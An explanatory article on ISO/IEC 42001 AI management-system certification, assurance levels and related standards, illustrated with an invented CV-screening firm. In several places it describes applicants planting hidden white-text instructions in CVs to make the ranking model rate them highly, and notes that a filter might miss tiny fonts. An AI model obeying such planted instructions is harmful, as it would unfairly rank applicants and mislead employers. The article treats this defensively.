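# Management-system standards and assurance levels for assessing AI systems

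## What standards, certificates and assurance levels are

A standard is a document in which experts and national representatives set out requirements, definitions or guidance for others to apply. Conformity assessment shows whether a company, product or person meets such requirements, and can result in a certificate. Aircraft makers and security vendors have used both for decades, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have only recently begun to do so.

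ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, so its auditors examine the organisation rather than a product. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, with seven levels for how deeply a laboratory examined the product. The phrase "certified AI" tends to blur distinctions that affect how much trust either result justifies.

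### An example: the CV-screening firm

The following case is invented but ordinary. A firm with about 150 employees sells a system that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them. The firm pays a large AI developer for access to a language model rather than training its own, and adds its own instructions, a scoring scheme and a web page where recruiters see the ranked list.

About 300 employers use the system, and their recruiters typically open only the top twenty CVs. It most affects the applicants, who did not choose the product, often do not know it exists and seldom learn why nobody called them. The firm revises its instructions and scoring every two weeks. The AI developer replaces the underlying model roughly every three months, on a date the firm does not control, and explains little about what has changed.

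The system may give lower scores to applicants with a gap in their employment, which would hurt parents and people who have been ill. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may happen with one version of the model and not with the next. An applicant may also attack the system by hiding an instruction to rate the candidate as excellent in the CV, using white text on a white background.

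### Who writes, who checks and who checks the checker

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write international standards through technical committees, to which their national member bodies contribute. A standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, according to the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary for this field. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

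ISO writes standards but does not certify organizations against them or issue certificates, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken about who certified it. Checking against a standard is a form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled, though the result can also be negative. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms. A requirement can fit this definition without being worth meeting.

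Three kinds of party can do the checking:

- **First party:** the organisation that provides the object, or is itself the object. If the CV-screening firm tests its own system, this is a first-party activity. It remains one if the firm hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control.
- **Second party:** somebody with a user's interest in the object, such as an employer that examines the system before buying it. ISO/IEC also place consumer groups here, and regulators who enforce product law to protect consumers.
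- **Third party:** a person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

After the examination, someone reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are fulfilled and, if so, issues a statement. ISO/IEC call this statement a declaration if a first party issues it and a certification if a third party does, but have no term for a second party's statement. "Self-certification", a term common in writing on AI, is therefore a declaration in the official vocabulary. Every statement has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and a buyer who does not read the scope may assume the statement covers far more than it does. For example, the CV-screening firm might hold a certificate that covers only its development office, while a subsidiary runs the live service. The statement gives assurance that the requirements were fulfilled,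 but by itself it gives the buyer no contractual or legal guarantee. To keep a certification valid, the certifier repeats parts of the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance.

Third-party assessments are often more thorough than self-assessments, but not always. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a facial emotion recognition system that they had rebuilt themselves, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They found that the data for the original version lacked the demographic information needed to judge fairness. After they replaced the datasets, testing exposed further weaknesses in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the system's performance. An outsider who only read the paperwork could have missed much of this. However, they were judging their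 own work, and for lack of time they covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, which an outside certifier might not have accepted.

ISO/IEC also defines independence more narrowly than many readers expect, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. A checker can therefore be independent while depending on fees from the firms it checks. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts and a survey of the literature on two certification schemes, reports a recurring criticism of the Common Criteria that vendors choose their own laboratory and may pick one that charges less, works faster or checks less thoroughly. This criticism concerns vendors' incentives and does not show how often they choose a laboratory for these reasons.

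Accreditation is the usual way to check certification bodies and laboratories themselves. An accreditation body, usually the national one, examines them and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. Certifiers of management systems are assessed against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is set out in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015). Accreditation covers the CV-screening firm's auditor, so it is not direct evidence about the firm. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certifiers may decide whether to seek accreditation. However, the European Union requires it for certifiers under its Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a law on certifying the security of IT products and services. That accreditation lasts at most five years before renewal.

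Accreditation bodies have an international organisation that arranges for them to recognise one another's work. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two earlier organisations, one concerned with certifiers and the other with laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

### Three objects of assessment

Almost anything can be the object of a conformity assessment, including a material, a design or a person. The three that matter most for AI are an organisation's management system, a product or AI system, and a single claim about either of them.

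A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives. An auditor of the CV-screening firm's management system would check who decides whether to accept a new version of the underlying model, how the firm considers the effects on applicants, and whether its records show that people follow the procedure. In principle, the auditor can do this without testing the system on any CVs.

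An assessor of the product runs CVs through it, for example by submitting pairs that differ only in a career gap, or by planting hidden instructions and watching the ranking. The result applies to the version tested, which is soon out of date because the product is updated every two weeks. A good management system is how the firm deals with this, which is one reason the two kinds of assessment complement each other.

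They cannot replace each other, though. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) points out that an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate the technical safety or security of the AI system that the organisation manages. The researchers split the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. They found that 89.9% of the audit entries conformed. They then graded the practices behind those entries, for instance on whether anyone monitored and improved them, and only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the category they defined as high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures show that practices can pass the same audit and still differ widely in quality, but they do not estimate what real audits overlook, because the researchers invented the operator and defined the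 category themselves.

The same researchers also reconstruct a real accident that involved weaknesses in both the vehicle and the company operating it. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed pull-over manoeuvre while the pedestrian was still underneath. It had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and its control software selected the wrong response. Remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also found fault with how the company communicated and reported the incident. Tests of the vehicle could have addressed the perception and control failures, but addressing poor reporting to authorities requires an assessment of the organisation.

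Certifiers enforce this boundary in their advertising rules. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification*, the guidance of a large British certifier, allows clients to put the mark for a certified management system on websites, vehicles and business cards, but forbids its use on products. The CV-screening firm could show such a mark on its letterhead, but putting it beside the ranked list of applicants would suggest that someone had certified the ranking.

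An assessment can also cover just a single claim, which is often the most useful thing for a buyer to have assessed. ISO/IEC distinguish two ways of confirming a claim. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, for example that the firm repeated its career-gap test after each of the last four model changes. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for example that the system will be suitable for ranking applicants for nursing jobs. Plausibility is a suitable standard for such claims because nobody can verify how a model will behave after an update that its developer has not yet released.

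### How demanding a requirement is, and how deeply somebody checked it

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system or organisation is true. An assurance level grades how deeply somebody checked the claim, not how demanding the claim is or how safe the system is. The strength of a requirement and the depth of the check can vary independently, and the table gives an example of each combination from the CV-screening firm, with illustrative numbers.

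| | Shallow check | Deep check |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak requirement** | The firm must have a written AI policy. An auditor reads the policy. | The system must keep a log entry for every ranking. A laboratory reads the source code and spends two weeks trying to produce a ranking that leaves no entry. |
| **Strong requirement** | A career gap must not change the score of an otherwise identical CV by more than one point in a hundred, for any type of job. The firm's director signs a declaration, and nobody outside the firm sees the data. | The limit on the effect of a career gap is again one point in a hundred. A laboratory writes 10,000 pairs of CVs that the firm has never seen, runs them and repeats the exercise after every model change. |

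The logging case deserves a high assurance level. A buyer could be very confident that the log is complete, yet the system could still push every parent returning to work to the bottom of the list. The director's declaration would mean a great deal to applicants if it were true, but the buyer has only the firm's word for it. A reader who sees only a grade cannot tell whether the claim leaves out what matters to applicants or lacks independent evidence.

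Existing schemes treat the two properties differently. Under the Common Criteria, as Ferreira and colleagues describe them, the vendor lists the security requirements its product meets in a document called the Security Target, and the level determines how detailed the documentation and examination must be. Vendors can therefore make very different claims about two firewalls at the same level. DO-178C, the equivalent standard for aircraft software, has five levels, based on the harm a failure could cause. Flight-critical software must meet more objectives than the passengers' entertainment system, with more independence between those who build it and those who verify it.

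The European Union's Cybersecurity Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines an assurance level much as above, as an indication of how a product was evaluated and not a measure of its security. At "basic", the lowest of the three levels, the minimum is a review of technical documents, and a scheme may let the manufacturer do the assessment itself. "Substantial" adds a search for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests of whether the security functions work. At "high", skilled testers must also try to break in. The Act also provides for each scheme to attach security requirements to each level, so a product at "high" may face both a harder examination and more requirements. According to the preamble, even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the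 European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), from January of that year, would repeal and replace the Act.

It makes sense to bundle strong requirements with deep checks, because deep checks are expensive and few people would pay a laboratory for weeks of work on a trivial claim. In the European Union's scheme for Common Criteria certificates, applicants have to justify the level they choose, and the certifier assesses whether it fits the risk of the intended use. Strong requirements and deep checks will therefore often occur together, but this results from good scheme design, and a buyer cannot assume it of a scheme that wasn't designed this way.

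Vague requirements are easily mistaken for strict ones. "The firm shall treat applicants fairly" sounds more demanding than a limit of one point in a hundred, but an assessor has to decide what counts as fair before checking it. One assessor may compare the scores of matched CVs, while another may compare how many men and women reach the top twenty, and the same system can pass one test and fail the other. More testing would make each assessor surer of their own answer but would not resolve the disagreement.

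## How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what it wants from its AI systems, write this down, act on it and check the results. Its clauses set no numerical limits. The standard applies to companies, public authorities and charities of any size, whether they develop AI systems, sell them or only use them.

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without deviations in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), so the Indian edition has the same clauses and control numbers as the original. Clauses 1 to 3 cover the standard's subject, references and terms, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes its underlying method as Plan-Do-Check-Act, a loop in which an organisation plans its work, does it, checks the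 results and corrects any problems. Organisations may implement the clauses in any order, though most clauses depend on the output of an earlier one.

| Clause | What goes in | What the organisation must have in writing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | The purpose of its AI systems, its role, the law, other people's expectations | The scope of the management system | The organisation |
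| 5 Leadership | The organisation's purpose and strategy | The AI policy | Top management |
| 6 Planning | The results of clauses 4 and 5 | The risk assessment and treatment processes, impact assessment results, Statement of Applicability and AI objectives | The organisation; designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk |
| 7 Support | The skills and resources the work needs | Evidence of competence, and any further documents the organisation finds necessary | The organisation |
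| 8 Operation | The plans and controls from clause 6 | The results of every risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment | The organisation |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measurements, audit findings, changes in circumstances | Results of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews | The organisation chooses what to measure; top management reviews the whole system |
| 10 Improvement | Failures to meet a requirement | What went wrong, what the organisation did and whether it worked | The organisation |

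Where the table lists "the organisation", the standard does not specify a role. Whether an outsider can find out who made a decision then depends on how the organisation has assigned responsibilities.

### Context, role and scope (clause 4)

An organisation first works out which internal and external issues affect its AI work, such as laws, contracts and competitors. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. Then it identifies its role. The CV-screening firm is a provider to the employers who buy its ranking and a customer of the large AI developer. The standard calls the applicants AI subjects. The firm's role can affect which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

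Next, the firm must determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address through the management system. An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves to be affected, which includes applicants. The firm could record that applicants want to know why they ranked low and decide not to address this, provided no law or contract obliges it to.

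The organisation then sets the scope, or boundary, of the management system. It must consider the issues and requirements it has just identified and document the scope, but clause 4 sets no minimum scope. If the CV-screening firm also sold a chatbot for recruiters, it could leave the chatbot out of the scope.

The scope also determines what "organization" and "top management" mean in the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines the first as only the part of a larger entity that lies inside the scope, and the second as whoever directs that part. If the scope covers only the development office, the head of that office can be top management for every later clause, and the firm's chief executive need not approve anything.

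### Leadership and the AI policy (clause 5)

Top management writes the AI policy, which must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Clause 5 does not require the policy to mention fairness, safety or any other particular value. Staff must know about the policy, but outsiders need only have access to it "as appropriate", so the CV-screening firm might show it to employers but not to applicants.

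Top management must also provide resources and build the requirements into the firm's ordinary business processes. It assigns responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting to top management on how well the system performs. The clause does not prevent one person from doing both, as is likely in a firm of 150 people.

### The line between acceptable and unacceptable risk (clause 6)

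The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, where an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse. Before assessing risks, the organisation has to set risk criteria, including which risks are acceptable, and the standard leaves that decision to the organisation. The CV-screening firm might let a career gap change a score by at most one point in a hundred, while a competitor might allow five. Both firms could conform to ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor who found that each had applied its own criterion properly would have no basis in clause 6 for preferring the stricter firm.

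This freedom is limited, because the organisation must design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results. It therefore can't change its criteria for acceptable risk whenever a product is late. It must also consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It assesses how likely each risk is, where that makes sense, determines the level of risk, compares that level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

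The choice of objectives matters as much as the criteria, because the assessment covers risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. Suppose the CV-screening firm's only objective is that recruiters agree with the ranking. If recruiters dislike career gaps, a system that penalises candidates for them would meet this objective very well. The standard has a second procedure that should still reveal the problem.

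This is the AI system impact assessment, a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. It covers the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes into account the technical and social setting and the applicable laws. The CV-screening firm would have to consider what happens to returning parents, and what happens if recruiters reject everyone below the top twenty without reading further. The firm documents the results and may share them with interested parties where it considers this appropriate. A separate standard from May 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, gives detailed guidance on such assessments (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

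The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, but those results do not determine the outcome. The firm could find that some parents will lose interviews, rate this as a moderate risk and accept it. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the remaining risk on the firm's behalf, although in this example applicants bear most of the harm.

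Clause 6 also requires AI objectives to be consistent with the policy and, "if practicable", measurable. For each objective, the organisation decides what it will do, who is responsible, what resources are needed, when the work will be finished and how to evaluate the result. An objective such as "fewer than one matched pair in a thousand differs by more than one point" would satisfy this clause, and so might "rank applicants responsibly" if the firm could argue that measurement was impracticable.

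### Choosing controls: Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

For each risk it wants to treat, the organisation chooses how to treat it and determines the controls it needs. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a review step, a test or a logging rule. The organisation can design its own controls or take them from Annex A or other sources. It then compares its controls with the 38 in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It does not have to use all 38.

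The annex arranges the controls in nine groups, A.2 to A.10:

- policies (3 controls)
- internal organisation (2)
- resources (5)
- impact assessment (4)
- the AI system's life cycle (9)
- data (5)
- information for interested parties (4)
- use of AI systems (3)
- relations with suppliers, customers and other third parties (3)

The controls in Annex A start at A.2.2 because each control has a matching entry in Annex B, where B.2.1 is the objective of the group. A list of controls that starts at A.2.1 is misnumbered and will not match an auditor's copy.

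The organisation records its choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies those it includes or leaves out. An extract from the CV-screening firm's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | Included | The firm must be able to reconstruct a ranking after a complaint |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | The AI developer replaces the underlying model about every three months |
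| A.7.6 Data preparation | Left out | The firm does not train a model |
| The firm's own control: remove invisible text from CVs before ranking | Added | Applicants can hide instructions in white text |

The third entry is weak. The firm does not train a model, but its system converts every CV into plain text before ranking it. That is arguably a form of data preparation, and the control in the fourth row changes that step. An auditor could use this argument to ask the firm to reconsider, because the statement gives reasons as well as decisions. A summary such as "uses 37 of 38 controls" would leave those reasons out.

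An organisation can justify leaving out a control if its risk assessment did not find the control necessary and no law or other external requirement imposes it. The organisation writes the criteria for that assessment itself, so one that tolerates more risk will tend to have fewer controls and still have a valid justification for the omissions.

Leaving out a control does not remove a requirement in the clauses. For example, a firm that left out control A.5.2, a process for assessing impacts, would still have to carry out impact assessments, because clause 6 requires every firm to have such a process.

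The statement also gives no grade for how well a control works. According to a note in the definition of "control" in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. The firm's filter for invisible text could catch white letters but miss letters in a one-point font, and its entry in the statement would be the same as if it caught both.

### What Annexes B, C and D do

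Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control and fills 25 of the standard's 51 pages. ISO and IEC label it normative, which marks it as an integral part of the standard, but most of its sentences use "should" where the clauses use "shall". An organisation must consider the guidance when it implements a control. It may then change the guidance or replace it with its own method without having to explain this in the Statement of Applicability.

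The guidance is more concrete than the controls, but often conditional. For example, it recommends that an organisation build fairness into its specifications, choice of data, model training and tests, but only if the organisation has defined fairness as an objective.

Annexes C and D are informative, meaning they offer background without requirements. Annex C lists eleven objectives that an organisation might adopt, among them fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability, and seven sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or immature technology. Each entry is only a few lines long, and organisations decide which are relevant to them. Annex D discusses how to use the standard in sectors such as health, finance and employment, and how to combine it with other management-system standards.

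### Support and operation (clauses 7 and 8)

Clause 7 covers the people and documents that the management system needs. The organisation must determine what skills its staff need, make sure they have them and keep evidence of this. For example, the CV-screening firm would need someone who can design a fair comparison between matched CVs. Staff must know the AI policy and the consequences of not following the requirements. The organisation must also control the versions of its documents, who can access them and how long it keeps them. For a firm that changes its scoring every two weeks, version control may be the most useful part of the clause, because without it nobody could later establish which scoring produced a disputed ranking. The amount of documentation can vary with the organisation's size and the complexity of its work.

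Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned under clause 6. It must put its controls into effect, monitor whether they work and consider corrections if they do not. It must also control the products and services it obtains from outside. The CV-screening firm cannot inspect the AI developer's model, but it could negotiate advance notice of replacements and run its own tests on each new version before switching to it.

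The organisation repeats its risk and impact assessments at intervals it sets, and when there are significant changes. ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "significant". If the firm treats every revision of its scoring as significant, it will repeat the assessments about 26 times a year. If it counts only replacements of the underlying model, it will repeat them about four times a year, and might miss a scoring change that affects applicants more than a new model does.

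Risk assessments are due when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but impact assessments only when changes "are proposed to occur". On a literal reading, a firm that discovers a model replacement after it has happened would need a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. The difference may just be loose drafting, and a careful firm would repeat both.

### Audit, review and correction (clauses 9 and 10)

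Clause 9 provides for three kinds of checking. First, the organisation monitors and measures its performance, choosing what to measure, how and when. The CV-screening firm could measure how often recruiters agree with the ranking, how much a career gap affects a candidate's position in it, or both. The standard doesn't prescribe a metric, but it requires methods that, as applicable, give valid results.

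The second check is the internal audit, in which an auditor examines whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether people put it into practice. The organisation may hire an outsider as the auditor. It must choose auditors to keep the audit objective and impartial, so the engineer who wrote the scoring scheme would be a poor choice to audit it. The results go to the relevant managers.

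In the third check, top management reviews the whole system. It considers earlier decisions, audit results, measurements, failures and changes in what interested parties expect, and then decides what to change. Audits and reviews happen "at planned intervals", but the standard does not specify how long those intervals should be.

Clause 10 applies when the organisation finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement it has not fulfilled. Suppose the CV-screening firm requires a career-gap test after each model replacement and discovers in August that nobody ran the test in June. The firm would first run the test and deal with any consequences, perhaps by telling employers that some rankings were unreliable. Then it would look for the cause. If the developer's notice went to an employee who had left, the firm would check whether other important notices go to the same address, redirect them and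 later verify that the new arrangement works. It would also record the failure, its actions and their results.

This procedure can be effective, but it applies only when a requirement has been broken. If the firm had never required the test, the rankings in June could have been just as unfair to parents without breaking the firm's own rules. Clause 10 would then apply only if the rankings broke some other requirement, such as one in a law or a contract with an employer.

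### The structure shared with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001

Many organisations already have a management system for something else, such as quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 follows the harmonised structure, a template that gives management-system standards identical clause numbers and titles, common definitions and much identical text. Clause 9, for example, covers performance evaluation in all three standards.

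If the CV-screening firm already conforms to ISO/IEC 27001, it can save work by extending its existing document control, internal audits, management review and corrective-action procedure to AI. It will also be familiar with the Statement of Applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 uses with different controls. Auditors can examine two or more subjects, such as information security and AI, in a combined audit.

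Annex D also supports combining the management systems because an AI system contains ordinary software and hardware, whose weaknesses can harm people just as weaknesses in the model can. The annex recommends managing security, safety, privacy and environmental impact for the AI system as a whole, and calls integration with the relevant standards essential for responsible development and use.

The standards share a structure, but their contents are not interchangeable. A list of information security risks would probably include the theft of CVs, but would be less likely to include lower scores for parents, since these don't involve the loss, alteration or disclosure of information. The firm can reuse the procedure for assessing risks, but has to reconsider what could go wrong and for whom.

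The standards also change at different times. ISO launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026 (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO 9001 without giving a year, so the reference did not go out of date.

### Publication, European adoption and possible revision

The standard took about four years to develop. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, set up an advisory group on an AI management-system standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO and IEC published the first edition that December. National bodies then began to adopt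 it. Standards Australia published an identical edition, *Information technology* (2024), on 16 February 2024, and the Indian one appeared that July.

CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved the 2023 text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026, "without any modification", according to the front matter of the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The changed year in the title has evidently confused some buyers. BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) says that the new version has no technical differences from the 2023 text, and that customers who bought the second version by mistake can ask about a refund.

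The adoption of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, though people could also think it does. Under EU product law, this presumption means that authorities presume a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A European standard has this effect only if the EU's Official Journal cites it, according to the Irish standards body in NSAI's *Information technology* (2026). Approval by CEN is a separate, earlier step. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Information technology* (2026), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

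In June 2026 the European organisations approved a different standard for that purpose, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as the first European standard developed to support the Act. According to BSI, the European Commission formally requested the standard. It is meant for companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. The Act generally classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk, so the CV-screening firm would have to look at EN 18286 even if it already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BSI describes the two standards as aligned, which suggests that the firm could reuse some of its work. EN 18286 must also be cited in the Official Journal before it can give a presumption of conformity.

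In June 2026, ISO listed ISO/IEC 42001 as published, with no revision or amendment in progress. According to the September 2025 plan by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the working group responsible for the standard intends to assess "possible revision of existing body of work" within about three years. The plan does not name ISO/IEC 42001 in this context. The subcommittee has started work on a companion document, ISO/IEC 42003, which ISO describes as guidance on implementing the standard, including the skills that professionals in the field need.

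ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its terms from the 2022 edition of another standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The subcommittee is preparing an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. Because ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition by date, and a dated reference covers only the edition cited, the new terms will probably not become part of ISO/IEC 42001 until ISO and IEC update the reference.

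## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires for transparency, robustness and accountability

ISO/IEC 42001's requirements for transparency, robustness and accountability come from a few clauses that apply to every organisation, and from controls on documents, tests and responsibilities that apply only if the organisation's Statement of Applicability includes them. The words "transparency" and "robustness" do not appear in any of the 38 controls in Annex A, and accountability appears only in the objectives of two groups of controls, on internal organisation and on third parties. All three are among the objectives in Annex C, which an organisation may adopt or ignore.

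### Transparency: who receives which information

CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of an international standard on transparency, defines an AI system as transparent if appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders. An organisation's transparency is different and concerns how it communicates its activities and decisions. Explainability is narrower than either, and means that people can understand the important factors behind a result. The CV-screening firm could publish its system's purpose, limits and test results and still be unable to explain why one applicant ranked 140th.

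"Appropriate" and "relevant" both call for judgement. Six controls bear most directly on transparency, and they leave much of that judgement to the organisation.

| What must exist | What an auditor can check | What is left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **A.6.2.7** Technical documentation for each relevant category of interested parties, in an appropriate form | The list of categories, the documents, and whether each category received them | Which categories are relevant and what each one needs |
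| **A.6.2.8** A decision on when the system keeps event logs, which must at least cover the time it is in use | Whether a ranking run during the audit leaves a log entry | Which events to log, what an entry contains and, within the law, how long to keep it |
| **A.8.2** The necessary information for users | Whether recruiters receive the information and can find it again | What counts as necessary |
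| **A.8.3** A way for interested parties to report adverse impacts | Whether a trial report reaches somebody | The form of the channel, and what happens to a report |
| **A.8.4** A documented plan for communicating incidents to users | The plan, and whether the firm followed it after the last incident | What counts as an incident and how fast to tell users, unless a law or contract settles this |
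| **A.8.5** A documented account of the organisation's obligations to report information to interested parties | Whether the account matches the laws and contracts that apply | Whether to disclose anything beyond those obligations |

Controls A.8.2 and A.8.4 concern users, who for the CV-screening system are recruiters. Annex B suggests telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, how accurate it is, how and when to override it, and how it has changed. It also suggests passing on relevant findings from the impact assessment, particularly harms that affect certain demographic groups. If the CV-screening firm followed this guidance, recruiters would learn that the system may mark down parents returning to work. The parents would learn this only if the firm counted applicants as a relevant category under A.6.2.7, if a law required it, or if somebody chose to tell them.

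Applicants can use control A.8.3 ("External reporting") directly, because it gives people outside the firm a way to tell the firm about harm. An email address on the application page would probably be enough. Annex B's single sentence of guidance gives unfairness as an example of an adverse impact and does not mention investigating or replying to reports.

NIST, the US standards agency, has matched the outcomes in its own AI risk management framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One outcome is that users and affected communities can report problems and appeal the system's outputs. NIST lists the guidance on A.8.2, A.8.3 and A.8.4 as the counterpart, but none of the three provides for an appeal, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives an applicant who reports an unfair ranking no right to a new ranking.

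The logging control is firmer because it sets a minimum period, but it does not specify what a log entry must contain. Annex B's suggestions include the date and time of each use, the data the system processed and any outputs outside the intended range. These would not be enough for the CV-screening firm to reconstruct a disputed ranking, because a score also depends on the scoring scheme and the version of the underlying model in use that day. The firm can look up its own scoring scheme if it controls versions properly, but it can identify the model version only if the firm recorded it at the time or the AI developer can supply it.

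### What ISO/IEC 12792 adds on transparency

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 12792 in November 2025, and European standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it. It is a taxonomy, meaning a systematic classification of the information that people might want about an AI system. It has four levels:

- **context**, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment
- **system**, such as its intended purposes, capabilities, limitations and precluded uses
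- **model**, such as the type of technology, the procedure for building it and the computing cost
- **dataset**, such as where the data came from, how somebody prepared them and what biases they have

The documentation can be modular, so the CV-screening firm could describe its own system and refer to the AI developer's documents for the underlying model. It could leave out any of the developer's recommended uses that are unrelated to ranking CVs. This saves work, but it doesn't make up for missing information in the developer's documents.

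ISO/IEC 12792 has no pass mark and no minimum set of disclosures for every system. CEN-CENELEC explains that its elements are useful in at least some cases, and that an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each. For example, publishing proprietary source code may be inappropriate, and revealing what data labellers earned may conflict with their privacy. The standard is probably most useful to buyers, who can ask two vendors for information under the same headings and see which headings each vendor leaves empty.

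### Robustness: requirements, tests, monitoring and data

Annex C describes robustness as a system's ability, or inability, to perform about as well on new data as on its training data or the data of typical operations. A draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), distinguishes unusual conditions inside the domain a system is meant for from conditions outside it. For a system meant to rank applicants for office jobs, unusual conditions inside the domain include spelling mistakes, odd layouts and deliberate attacks, such as instructions in white text. CVs from nurses would be outside the domain.

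Robustness also differs from performance in ordinary conditions. A system that gave every CV a score of 50 would be stable but useless for comparing candidates.

| What must exist | What an auditor can check | What is left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **A.6.2.2** Documented requirements for new AI systems and material enhancements | Whether the specification exists and covers the latest enhancement | What the requirements are, whether robustness is among them, and what counts as material |
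| **A.6.2.4** Documented verification and validation measures, with criteria for their use | The test plan, the criteria and the test records | Which tests to run, on which data and with what pass mark |
| **A.6.2.6** Documented elements for ongoing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Monitoring records, and what the firm did when they showed a problem | What to monitor, how often, and which values should trigger action |
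| **A.7.4** Documented requirements for data quality, and data that meet them | A sample of the data against the requirements | The requirements themselves |

"Verification" and "validation" have their software-testing meanings here, which differ from those in conformity assessment. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, gives these definitions (ISO/IEC, 2025). The CV-screening system could pass verification by meeting its specification but fail validation because the specification omitted what employers need.

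Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define and document its measures and criteria, but not to evaluate the system against them. Only the guidance says that the system "should be evaluated against the documented criteria". A.6.2.5 partly closes this gap by requiring the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, though the organisation still decides which requirements are appropriate. NIST's framework goes further because its outcomes include demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable.

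If a system misses its own criteria, the guidance recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage the deficiencies, including those in the intended use and the performance requirements. The CV-screening firm could therefore respond to a failed test by improving the system, withdrawing it for certain jobs or relaxing the requirement. An auditor should be able to see from the records which it did. Relaxing the requirement would be awkward to justify if the firm had judged the original limit necessary in its impact assessment.

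Annex B does name one specific metric, the F1 score, as an example. It combines two kinds of error in a system that sorts cases into yes and no:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

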